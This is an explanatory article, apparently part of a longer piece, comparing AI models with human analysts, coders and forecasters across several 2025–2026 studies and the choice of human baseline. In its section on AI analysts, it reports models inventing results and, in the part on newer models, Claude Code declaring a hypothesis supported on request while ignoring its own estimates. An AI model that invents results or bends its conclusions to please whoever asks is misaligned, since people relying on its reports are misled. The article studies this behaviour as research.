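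Nobody knows the right answer to either question, so these studies measure how much the answers vary rather than an error rate. Two studies from 2026 compare people and a model on the same analysis. One uses simulated data with a known answer, and the other uses real trading data with no known answer.

### The 2016 contest

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions for a contest that statisticians had entered ten years earlier. Each entrant wrote one script to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. The organisers, Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), describe the design in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*. They took 58 background variables for 4,802 cases from a real study of pregnancy and child development, then simulated who received the treatment and each person's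 outcome. They created 100 datasets in each of 77 settings, which differed in, for example, how many people received the treatment and how much its effect varied from person to person.

The task is hard because the treatment is not assigned at random. Members who sign up for the fund's course are probably already keener savers, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the course's effect. In the contest's notation, each person has an outcome *Y*(1) with the treatment and *Y*(0) without it, but a dataset contains only one of the two. The scripts had to estimate the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) among the people who received the treatment, which meant using similar untreated people to estimate how the treated would have fared without it. The organisers had simulated both outcomes, so they knew the true average. They also assured entrants that the 58 variables included everything needed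 for a fair comparison.

One of the main scores was the root mean squared error, or RMSE. If *e*ᵢ is the script's estimate for dataset *i*, *t*ᵢ is the true effect and *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the outcome, then

RMSE = √[ (1/7,700) × Σ ((*e*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ)² ].

Dividing by *σ*ᵢ puts all the datasets on one scale, on which statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 large. Squaring gives big errors much more influence than small ones. A script that was almost perfect on 7,699 datasets but wrong by 1,000 standard deviations on the last would have an RMSE of about 11.4.

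Each script also had to give a 95% interval for every effect, from a lower bound *l*ᵢ to an upper bound *u*ᵢ. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the truth:

coverage = (number of datasets in which *l*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ) / 7,700.

It should be about 0.95. Since a script can achieve that with uselessly wide intervals, Perrett and colleagues also measured the intervals' average length.

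### Twenty scripts from one model

Perrett and colleagues asked the model for a script 20 times and ran each one on all the datasets.

| Scripts | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | Crashed |
| 5 | Ran, with an RMSE between 3.07 and about 219 billion |
| 4 | Ran, with more ordinary errors, but did worse than the eight below |
| 8 | Ran, with an RMSE close to that of middle-ranking human entries |

The comparison group was nine entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians. Their RMSEs had a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with 58 billion for the model's scripts. The best human entries beat every script the model wrote. A user who asked the model once had a 40% chance of getting a competitive script and a 40% chance of getting one that crashed or gave absurd results.

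Two scripts account for almost all of the standard deviation of 58 billion. The interquartile range is less affected by such extremes because it measures the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which contain the middle half of the results. Among the 17 scripts that ran, the 75th percentile is the script with an RMSE of 3.07, which makes the interquartile range about 3. That is still around a hundred times the standard deviation of the human entries, so the model was inconsistent in this test by either measure.

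People did less well at estimating uncertainty. Intervals from one of the best human entries, a method called Bayesian additive regression trees, contained the true value only about 82% of the time. The model's eight better scripts had lower coverage than most of the human entries, even though their intervals were longer. One of its worst scripts had coverage close to 95%, but only because its intervals were on average more than 65 billion standard deviations long.

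### How the scripts went wrong

All eight of the better scripts used an existing software package for causal forests, a method that combines many decision trees. In most of the others, the model wrote its own code for a weighting method, which makes the untreated group resemble the treated one by counting some untreated people more than others. An untreated person whose background gives them an estimated probability *p* of receiving the treatment gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). This weight is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 99 when *p* is 0.99, but it reaches a trillion when *p* is within about a trillionth of 1.

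Perrett and colleagues print all the model's scripts, and the code suggests why some errors were so large. At least three of the five worst scripts put no limit on these weights. Three of the four more ordinary ones included a standard safeguard, keeping *p* between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no weight could exceed 99. Perrett and colleagues also found incorrect formulas, and straight-line models fitted to data that the instructions described as nonlinear to varying degrees.

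The published figures also suggest that some of the largest errors were concentrated in very few datasets. If a script fails on only one dataset, its RMSE will be √7,700, or about 88, times its average error. For two of the five worst scripts, the ratio is about 83. This is not proof, because errors in opposite directions can also produce a high ratio by cancelling out in the average. But if one dataset is responsible, the same script would almost always have given an unremarkable answer to a user with a single dataset. The script with an RMSE of 3.07 has a ratio of only 1.1, so it was probably wrong by about the same amount on nearly every dataset.

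The size of an error is also a poor guide to its severity. Any statistician would reject an estimate of a billion standard deviations, but an interval that is slightly too narrow is much harder to notice and might lead the fund to expand a course that doesn't work. Perrett and colleagues reply that people often fail to check a model's output, and they cite a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service caused by AI-written code.

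### Does the contest show that experts are better?

Perrett and colleagues conclude that language models do not consistently perform at the level of human experts. Their evidence is strong for what they tested, which was one model writing each finished script from a single prompt. It is weaker for a model working as an analyst would, because they describe no step in which the model ran or revised its code.

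They answer the objection that better prompting might have helped by saying that writing a better prompt would require statistical expertise, so the credit would belong to the person who wrote it. This is a reasonable reply about prompts, but letting a model run its own script takes no expertise. The three crashes happened because the data contained a category that was missing from the rows used to fit the statistical model. A trial run could have exposed this, and probably also the script that was wrong nearly everywhere. It would have been much less likely to reveal an error confined to one dataset in 7,700.

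The human teams could not see the contest's datasets either, and they had no leaderboard or chance to resubmit before the first results. But the organisers announced the contest on 21 April 2016 and presented preliminary results in May, so teams could spend days or weeks on an entry and test it on their own data. Many submitted methods they already knew well. The organisers also restarted one human entry many times because it often failed to run, whereas the model's three failures counted against it.

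The human group may look slightly better than it was. Dorie and colleagues left out entries whose submitters did not describe them. All of these had performed poorly, though it is unclear how many belonged to the part of the contest that Perrett and colleagues reused. The nine teams also exclude six entries with simple or outdated methods, which Perrett and colleagues treat as a separate group. Adding those six would not reverse the comparison, because their results also varied far less than the model's.

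Contamination probably did not help the model much. The contest's simulation code and results have been public for years. The published report names Bayesian additive regression trees among the best methods, but none of the 20 scripts used them.

Perrett and colleagues scored only Codex 5.2, after a pilot in which the more general ChatGPT 5.2 Pro did worse. OpenAI had released newer models by the time they published in June 2026. Later studies of AI analysts have used different data, so the contest's results are still about one model that had no way to test its work.

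### A model and 164 finance teams

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, used the materials of an earlier project in which 164 research teams analysed the same 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. The teams tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over time, and reported their estimates as a percentage change per year. Huang, Menkveld and Yu let a language model correct its code when it failed.

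Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the teams' instructions and a description of the data, but could not give it the trades themselves because they were confidential. The model wrote code, a program ran it on the researchers' own computers, and the model revised it in response to error messages until the code produced every required result. The researchers collected 158 complete sets of estimates. The table gives the results for three hypotheses, in per cent per year.

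| Hypothesis | Median, people | Median, model | Interquartile range, people | Interquartile range, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| H3: clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| H5: share of clients' trades made with market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The question about volume was fairly simple because the data already marked which trades belonged to clients. The median answers from people and the model were similar, and the model gave almost the same answer every time. The question about market efficiency required more judgment because analysts first had to choose how to measure it, and the medians were further apart.

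H5 was also supposed to be simple, but the model's answers varied five times as much as people's. About a tenth of its estimates showed the share of market orders growing by 120% a year or more, while 90% of the teams estimated growth of about 1% or less. A share can't exceed 100%, so it could more than double every year for long only if it started close to zero. The model's high estimates are almost certainly wrong, even without a reference answer. The program that ran the code checked for crashes and missing results, so it would not have caught implausible numbers.

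Huang and colleagues describe the model's results as generally less spread out than people's. The model's interquartile range was narrower on only three of the six hypotheses. It was equal to people's on one, slightly larger on another, and larger on H5. The middle 80% of estimates supports the claim better, since the model's range was narrower on every hypothesis except H5.

### An "error" that may be correct

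Huang and colleagues use "errors" in the study's title to mean an AI's systematic departures from the distribution of human results. They chose this standard because the human results reflect accepted practice, and they say they take no position on whether the departures are right or wrong. Under this definition, the 164 teams as a group cannot be in error, and a model that reproduced all their mistakes in the same proportions would have no errors.

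Huang and colleagues broke each analysis into a series of choices to find where the differences came from. The market efficiency analysis involved seven choices, such as whether to remove outliers and whether to use daily, monthly or annual figures, which together allow 1,440 different analyses. The model used few of these. In all 158 runs it estimated the change by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams averaged relative changes from one period to the next. About a third of the teams removed or limited outliers, but the model never did.

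At least one of these departures was probably an improvement. Teams that averaged relative daily changes often got hugely negative annual figures, because small distortions build up when daily changes are converted into a yearly rate. The model avoided this by fitting a trend line. Huang and colleagues still count the difference as an AI error under their definition, but they acknowledge that researchers would welcome it.

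Huang and colleagues also considered whether weak human teams had made the comparison misleading. Only eight of the 164 teams were in the top quarter for all three of the researchers' academic standing, how well others could reproduce their results from their code, and peer reviewers' ratings. When Huang and colleagues recalculated each team's result from its main choices, the medians for these eight were very close to those for all the teams. The gap between people and the model is therefore probably not due to incompetent teams distorting the human median.

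That is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the eight teams were right. Reviewers may give high ratings to analyses that follow the field's habits, including its bad ones. Eight is also too few to estimate how often good analysts produce an extreme result.

The original project's findings may have been in the model's training data. Huang and colleagues gave the model the first halves of several paragraphs from the published paper, and it could not complete any of them accurately. This makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out. Training on the human results would probably have made the model's choices more like people's, so the real difference could be larger than the one they measured.

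### Why the extreme results change sides

Most of the absurd estimates in the finance project came from people, whereas in the 2016 contest they came from the model. One team in the finance project estimated that a measure of clients' trading costs had fallen by more than 6 million per cent a year. That answer accounts for nearly all of the human average of −38,276%. The human median was 0.1%, and the model's lowest estimate on the same question was −96%.

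Much of this reversal comes from the choice of method. Some calculations are fragile, meaning they usually work but can occasionally produce almost any number. In the contest, the model often wrote such a calculation itself, while the best human entries used flexible methods with established software. In the finance project, people chose fragile methods more often than models did. Percentage changes, for example, are fragile when a quantity is close to zero. A trading cost that goes from 0.01 to 1 has risen by 9,900%. A trend line fitted to the costs themselves is much less sensitive to a day with a jump like that.

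The human groups also differed. The nine contest teams had volunteered to demonstrate methods for this kind of problem. The finance project had 164 teams with a wide range of experience, and having so many teams made it more likely that someone would submit a number that a colleague would have questioned.

The contest was also far more likely to expose a rare failure, because it ran every script on 7,700 datasets, while the finance project had only one. If each of the model's 158 finance analyses had a flaw that caused a disastrous error on one dataset in 7,700, the chance of seeing even one such error in the finance project would be about 2%. The model's less extreme results there are therefore weak evidence that its code was safe to use on other data.

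The comparison also depends on how spread is measured. On the question about clients' trading costs, the interquartile range was 5.9 for both people and the model, but the standard deviation was 15 for the model and about 490,000 for people. Perrett and colleagues used the standard deviation to show that the model was inconsistent, although on this question people were far less consistent by that measure.

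Letting the model revise its code probably also helped, since code that crashed could not reach the final results. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the improvement came from revision, and the H5 results suggest that revision alone is not enough.

### Disagreement among AI analysts

Replacing human analysts with a model does not remove the disagreement that many-analysts studies have found. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models from the Claude and Qwen families to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data from 2018. The models could write, run and revise code, and the researchers told them exactly what quantity to estimate.

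An AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. Some of the instructions had encouraged the models to look for a particular conclusion. With neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% of those by the weakest models. These figures are closer to an error rate than any measure of spread is, but they have no human baseline because nobody has audited the original human teams' analyses of the football data in the same way. The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been least likely to notice faults in its own analyses.

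The analyses that passed still disagreed. On a question about television news and political views, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as how many background variables to include and whether to combine several election years.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a fund that tracks American shares. Much of the disagreement came from a few identifiable choices. For example, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers to that question. Both answers could be right, since the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls, but a reader who saw only "volume rose"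 or "volume fell" would be misled.

None of the 150 agents averaged relative changes, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance project did. Gao and Xiao used different data from those teams, and they acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line. Still, their result agrees with that of Huang and colleagues, who used models from another company. Several models may therefore share a tendency that differs from common human practice. The tendency seems to have been a good one in this case, but a shared tendency to choose a bad method would have caused correlated errors, which extra runs would not reveal.

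Using a mixture of models would give some protection, because all of the agents running Claude Opus chose one kind of efficiency measure and 87% of those running Claude Sonnet chose another. Letting agents review one another's work in writing was less useful. Many changed their methods afterwards, but the spread of estimates hardly changed.

Agents agreed much more after seeing the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these changes, so the increased agreement was not independent confirmation of the agents' results.

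### Newer models on the immigration question

Some models use about as wide a range of methods as people. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration data that the 73 human teams had analysed to two newer systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5. They ran each system twenty times, and both could run code and search the web. Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as people did. Claude Code tried far more specifications, averaging 53 estimates per run, compared with 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams.

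Both systems' estimates were mostly similar to the human ones. On questions about jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither system's distribution of estimates differed significantly from the human teams'. Both systems differed from people when combining several attitudes into a single scale. These results are better evidence than the 2016 contest of what recent models can do with ordinary tools. But the systems could have looked up the published findings, and an estimate that matches the human ones may still be wrong.

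Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether bias affected the results. An earlier reanalysis had found that the human researchers' views on immigration were associated with the statistical models they chose and the conclusions they reached. Agents instructed to take an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed much the same, so on this measure they were less biased than the human researchers.

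The models were much easier to influence with a direct request. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates barely changed, but it stopped applying the rule for drawing a conclusion from them. Reviewers who checked only the numbers in its reports would have missed the problem. Bertran and colleagues found a similar effect across their three datasets, where support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking instructions than with sceptical ones.

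Human analysts did not receive the same instruction in these experiments, so the results can't show that people would have resisted it. An employee who wants to please a manager may also overstate a weak result. The practical risk is greater with a model because someone can request another analysis in minutes and keep only the one they like.

### Running the contest again

A new version of the 2016 contest could settle more than another study of real data, because the true answers are known for simulated datasets. Dorie and colleagues have published their simulation code, and new settings would make it harder for a model to benefit from anything it had read about the original contest. A current model and human analysts would receive the same instructions, practice data and time, and both could run and revise their code. The organisers would define a disastrous error in advance, then report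 the typical error, the coverage and the share of scripts that made a disastrous error on any dataset.

Estimating how often the model fails disastrously would take many more than 20 attempts. If 20 scripts all avoided disaster, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 scripts with no disastrous failures.

The fund has a good case for using the model if its own analysts would do the work less accurately. It would not have a good case for using the model unsupervised if the model wrote disastrous scripts more often than the analysts did, even if its typical script was better. If the fund reused a script for years, it would eventually run it on a dataset that made it fail.

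If one fixed version of the model produced 300 scripts without a disaster and matched the best specialist teams in accuracy and coverage, the result would be a problem for critics who trust only known experts. Perrett and colleagues argue that expertise requires consistency, and by that standard the result would count strongly in the model's favour.

The objection to ranking models and human analysts would be strongest if the winner depended on the measure, as it does for clients' trading costs in the finance project. It would be much weaker if the same side had the smaller typical error, better coverage and fewer extreme errors in nearly all settings.

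## How the result changes with the people tested

Suppose the pension fund wants to sort 10,000 news articles by whether they report financial trouble at a company. Before using a model, it could compare the model with crowd workers, its own trainees, its best analyst, or several analysts voting together. With the same answers, the model might beat some of these and lose to others. Studies of text labelling, forecasting and professional work show how much the result depends on this choice.

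### Labelling text

Social scientists label texts to count things such as how many tweets support a law. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The model was about 25 percentage points more accurate and cost about a thirtieth as much per label, according to the summary in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025). This is little evidence of how the model compares with trained staff, because the study treated trained research assistants' labels as the correct answers.

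Bermejo and colleagues set a harder task and recruited better-informed people. They used 210 Spanish news articles that mentioned a government programme for paying towns' overdue bills. Coders had to list the municipalities in each article, count them, say whether the article criticised the municipal government, and identify who made the criticism and whom it targeted. The last two questions often require political knowledge, since an article may name a councillor without saying which party runs the town. The researchers, who have graduate training in related subjects, wrote the reference answers, and a second reader independently coded every article.

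The human coders were 146 students at a Spanish university, who each read three articles for course credit. Four models from 2024 or earlier scored higher than the students on all five tasks, although GPT-3.5's lead at identifying the critic was not statistically significant. When the researchers kept only the students with above-median scores, they roughly matched GPT-3.5 but still did worse than GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This selection favored the students, because someone could reach the top half partly by guessing well on 15 questions.

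The students were beginners, 19 years old on average, and they did better on their second article than on their first, so some were probably still learning the task. Someone who had already coded 200 articles might have done much better. The second expert reader gave exactly the same answer as the first on 82% to 91% of articles, depending on the task. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat the students, fell slightly short of that level of agreement on the first three tasks.

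Bermejo and colleagues also report that the models were far more consistent than the students. Two students agreed on whether an article contained criticism only 58% of the time, whereas two runs of the same model agreed at least 97% of the time. But this compares two different people with one model asked twice, and one student asked twice would probably have been more consistent than two students.

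Language models can outperform experts when the correct answer is a known fact. Bermejo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Törnberg in which GPT-4 correctly identified a politician's party from a single tweet 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the majority vote of expert coders. A politician's party is public record, so the answers could be scored without relying on expert opinion.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite problem. The researchers gave models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled. The best of the four models without extended reasoning averaged about 69%, and the researchers concluded that there was a notable gap between models and experts. But they did not ask any experts to label the items again, and a single expert would probably have disagreed with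 some of the consensus labels, as the second reader did in the Spanish study.

### One test with six human baselines

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested several groups of people on the same task. The task was to decide whether a form of "they" in each of 174 Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or one particular person. More than 40 combinations of model and instructions labelled all the comments, and 73 people labelled 48 each.

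Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English language were no more accurate (68.5% correct) than those who did not (69.0%). Seven local students, whom Hartmann had recruited for their good results in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, although English was not their first language. With so few students, the difference between them and the crowd workers was not statistically significant (*p* = .104).

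The table compares these groups with the study's best model, Kimi K3, and with an invented model that gets 80% right.

| Human baseline | Accuracy | Invented model, 80% | Kimi K3, 94.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who claimed expertise | 68.5% | Wins | Wins |
| Other crowd workers | 69.0% | Wins | Wins |
| The 20 people left after removing weak performers | 78.5% | Wins | Wins |
| Local students | 80.8% | Loses | Wins |
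| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2% | Loses | Wins |
| Best person | 95.7% | Loses | Loses |

The 80% model beats half of these baselines and loses to the other half, so a headline could accurately say that AI does better or worse than people, depending on the baseline.

Kimi K3 lost only to the best person, who may not be better than the model. That person made about two errors in 48 comments. Someone whose true accuracy was 90% would do at least that well about 13% of the time, and with 73 people taking part, the highest score probably reflects some luck. But the models did worse on that person's comments than on the full set, so those comments may have been unusually hard. Testing the same person on a second batch would help show how much of the score was skill. The fund would need that information anyway, because it has to choose an analyst before seeing how well they do the work.

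### Means, medians, best scores and votes

A group's mean accuracy is what an employer would get on average from a member picked at random. The median is less affected by a few people who do very badly, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. The gap between the two can be very large when errors have no upper limit, as in the finance project, where a single answer dominated the human average for trading costs.

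The best score in a group tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 73 will be about 2.4 above it. This happens even if everyone is equally skilled and the scores differ only through luck. A model could therefore beat the best person in a small study and lose to the best person in a large one, even if the two groups were equally skilled.

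A vote combines people's answers instead of choosing between them. Suppose three coders answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The three coders' vote is right 89.6% of the time, so a model that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than each coder alone but less accurate than their vote.

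The vote helps less if the coders make the same mistakes. Suppose all three coders get the same one question in ten wrong and err independently on the rest. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. If they always make identical errors, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Voting can also lower accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If three independent coders each have a 40% chance of being right, the majority has a 35% chance.

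People's errors seem to have overlapped in Hartmann's study. Roughly ten people voted on each comment, and individually they were right about 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of nine such people would be right at least 90% of the time, but the actual vote was right 86.2% of the time. One shared error involved "everyone" and "no one", which the instructions classed as plural but many people treated as referring to an unspecified person.

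A vote is a fair baseline if the fund would otherwise pay three people to read every article, but a demanding one if it would pay only one person. The model's users could also run it several times or combine several models.

### Forecasting

Evaluating forecasters depends especially heavily on human baselines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise has not achieved much. A score is meaningful only when compared with how others did on the same questions, or on questions of known difficulty.

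The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that scores AI systems alongside the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The test uses Brier scores. A forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* scores (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and the test averages these scores over all questions. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

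In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, did better than the public but worse than superforecasters on the same test. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year.

Both human scores are based on the median forecast for each question, which pools people's answers and is usually more accurate than a typical person's forecast.

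| | Event 1 (happened) | Event 2 (did not happen) | Event 3 (happened) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.18 |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.24 |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 10% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Median forecast | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.04 |

Each of the three people makes one bad forecast, and the median of their forecasts excludes it. A model with a score of 0.10 would beat all three people but lose to that median. By the time a model first beats the public's median forecast on ForecastBench, it has probably been better than most members of the public for some time.

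The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system also ranked above that median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from the superforecasters in autumn 2026.

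Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, thinks ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline is too weak. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time and did not work in teams. About eight of them answered each question, whereas even a basic job for a client involves at least 16, who can also update their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right that a hurried group is a different baseline from a team working normally.

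The market price, another human forecast, is harder to beat because it pools the views of everyone trading. Participants in ForecastBench see the current price for some questions. *The copier line*, an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably did better. An AI system could therefore match the superforecasters largely by repeating the crowd's forecast. GPT-4.5 seems to have done something like this, since its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

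Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids some of these problems by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same months and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combines the forecasts within each group, using the median for yes-or-no questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, effectively a tie (*p* = .935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

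The tie depends on who is in each team. The same professionals beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot, though the professional team led by only 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. Individual rankings are noisier than team scores, but pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. The top bot alone trailed the professional team by 4.51 points. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July result on ForecastBench, cites Metaculus's professionals as having led every round "by a large margin", which was no longer true by the spring.

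The same rank can also look very different depending on which entrants are counted. A bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with 1,130 human entrants, which put it in about the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it 33rd against only the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore in this smaller group, and over a thousand of the people below it had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

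Bots did far better in the summer contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished first and second in September. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The leading systems are mostly specialised products, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

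### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval, a test released in 2025, compares models with experienced professionals. People from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, with a finished response to each. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that response with a model's without knowing which was which. The main result is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied.

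A win-or-tie rate measures which reports graders prefer, not how many errors the reports contain. Two reports can tie because both are correct or because both contain the same mistake, and a grader may prefer a report with an error if the rest is clearer. Counting ties for one side also makes that side look better. If a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 45, its win-or-tie rate is 55% even though it lost more often than it won, and the professionals' rate is 70%.

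A win rate also doesn't show how much each side wins by. In the spring 2026 round at Metaculus, the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. But the average difference was only 1.25 points, almost a tie, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

*TasteVal*, which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, sets a higher standard by using the best of about three expert attempts at each task. Its main measure is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed, so a score of 2 means the model needed half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's score averages about six runs, so one lucky run could not account for it. Because the test compares the model's average with the experts' best, the result is strong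 evidence that the model was more efficient than a typical expert on these tasks.

The choice of expert score can change the result for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, which counts as a loss to the best expert attempt but might have been a win against the average one. A larger group of experts would probably have set a higher score for Opus 5.5 to beat. The tasks give fast, clear scores, which much research lacks, and the experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. An employer comparing the model with available staff would also consider cost, which averaged $282 per run for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

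Averages can also hide experts' valuable ability to judge which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and scientists to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The scientists were right about 20% of the time and the models between 14% and 26%, so some models beat the average expert. Both groups also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The scientists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave.

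A laboratory that acted only on the most confident predictions would therefore have done much better with the scientists than with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but it would not have had many predictions to act on. The scientists were 20% accurate overall and at least 5% accurate in every group, so no more than about a fifth of their predictions can have been in the group that was 80% accurate.

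### A formal rule for replacing an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the choice of baseline into a statistical rule. At least three people and the model label the same items, of which 50 to 100 are usually enough. No separate reference answer is needed, because the test measures how well each annotator agrees with the others. For items with fixed categories, it works as follows:

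1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Let *M* be the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and *H* the proportion on which the person's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose an allowance, *ε*, for the extra cost and effort of using people. Test whether *M* is significantly greater than *H* − *ε*.
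4. Repeat this for every person, using a stricter threshold for significance because several tests give more chances of a false positive.
5. Count the people for whom the test is significant. If they make up at least half of the group, the model may replace a human annotator.

In the invented example below, three analysts and a model each label 100 articles. The last two columns show whether the model passes the test against each analyst.

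| Analyst left out | Model closer to the others | Tie | Analyst closer to the others | *M* | *H* | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 76 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 25 | 69 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.75 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 6 | 82 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Fail | Fail |

The allowance reflects the value placed on saving people's time. With an allowance of 0.1, the model passes against two of the three analysts and the fund may use it, but with the same labels and no allowance, it passes against only one and the fund may not use it.

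The model agrees with the group less often than analyst C does, whichever allowance the fund chooses, so the rule can justify replacing a typical member of the group but not its best member. The rule suits an employer who would otherwise assign the articles to whoever is free. If C normally does all the work, the fund should look only at C's row.

Calderon and colleagues also propose averaging the values of *M* to compare different models. The average here is about 0.91, which they interpret as the probability that the model is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. Most of that average comes from ties, because the model was strictly closer to the other annotators in only 15% of the comparisons.

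The rule does not correct for errors that the whole group makes. If all three analysts misread the same accounting term, a model that reads it correctly will lose marks and a model that shares the mistake will gain them. A group of careless crowd workers would also be easier to replace than a group of specialists. In the study's experiments, leading models of the time such as GPT-4o passed on eight of ten labelled datasets. The annotators ranged from crowd workers to experts across the datasets, so each pass shows only how a model compares with the annotators of that dataset.

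### Testing everyone on the same items

The fund could settle much of this by giving the same 1,000 articles to crowd workers, its regular staff, the analyst with the best earlier record, and a panel of three such analysts who vote on each label. It would have to choose the best analyst before the test, so that nobody counted as the expert because of a lucky score. The model would label the articles several times, to show how much its answers vary between runs and whether combining them helps.

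People who compare models with the staff who normally do the work should reject a model that makes more errors than those staff, even if it makes fewer than crowd workers. They could still accept a model that makes more errors than the best analyst, as long as that analyst would not be doing the labelling.

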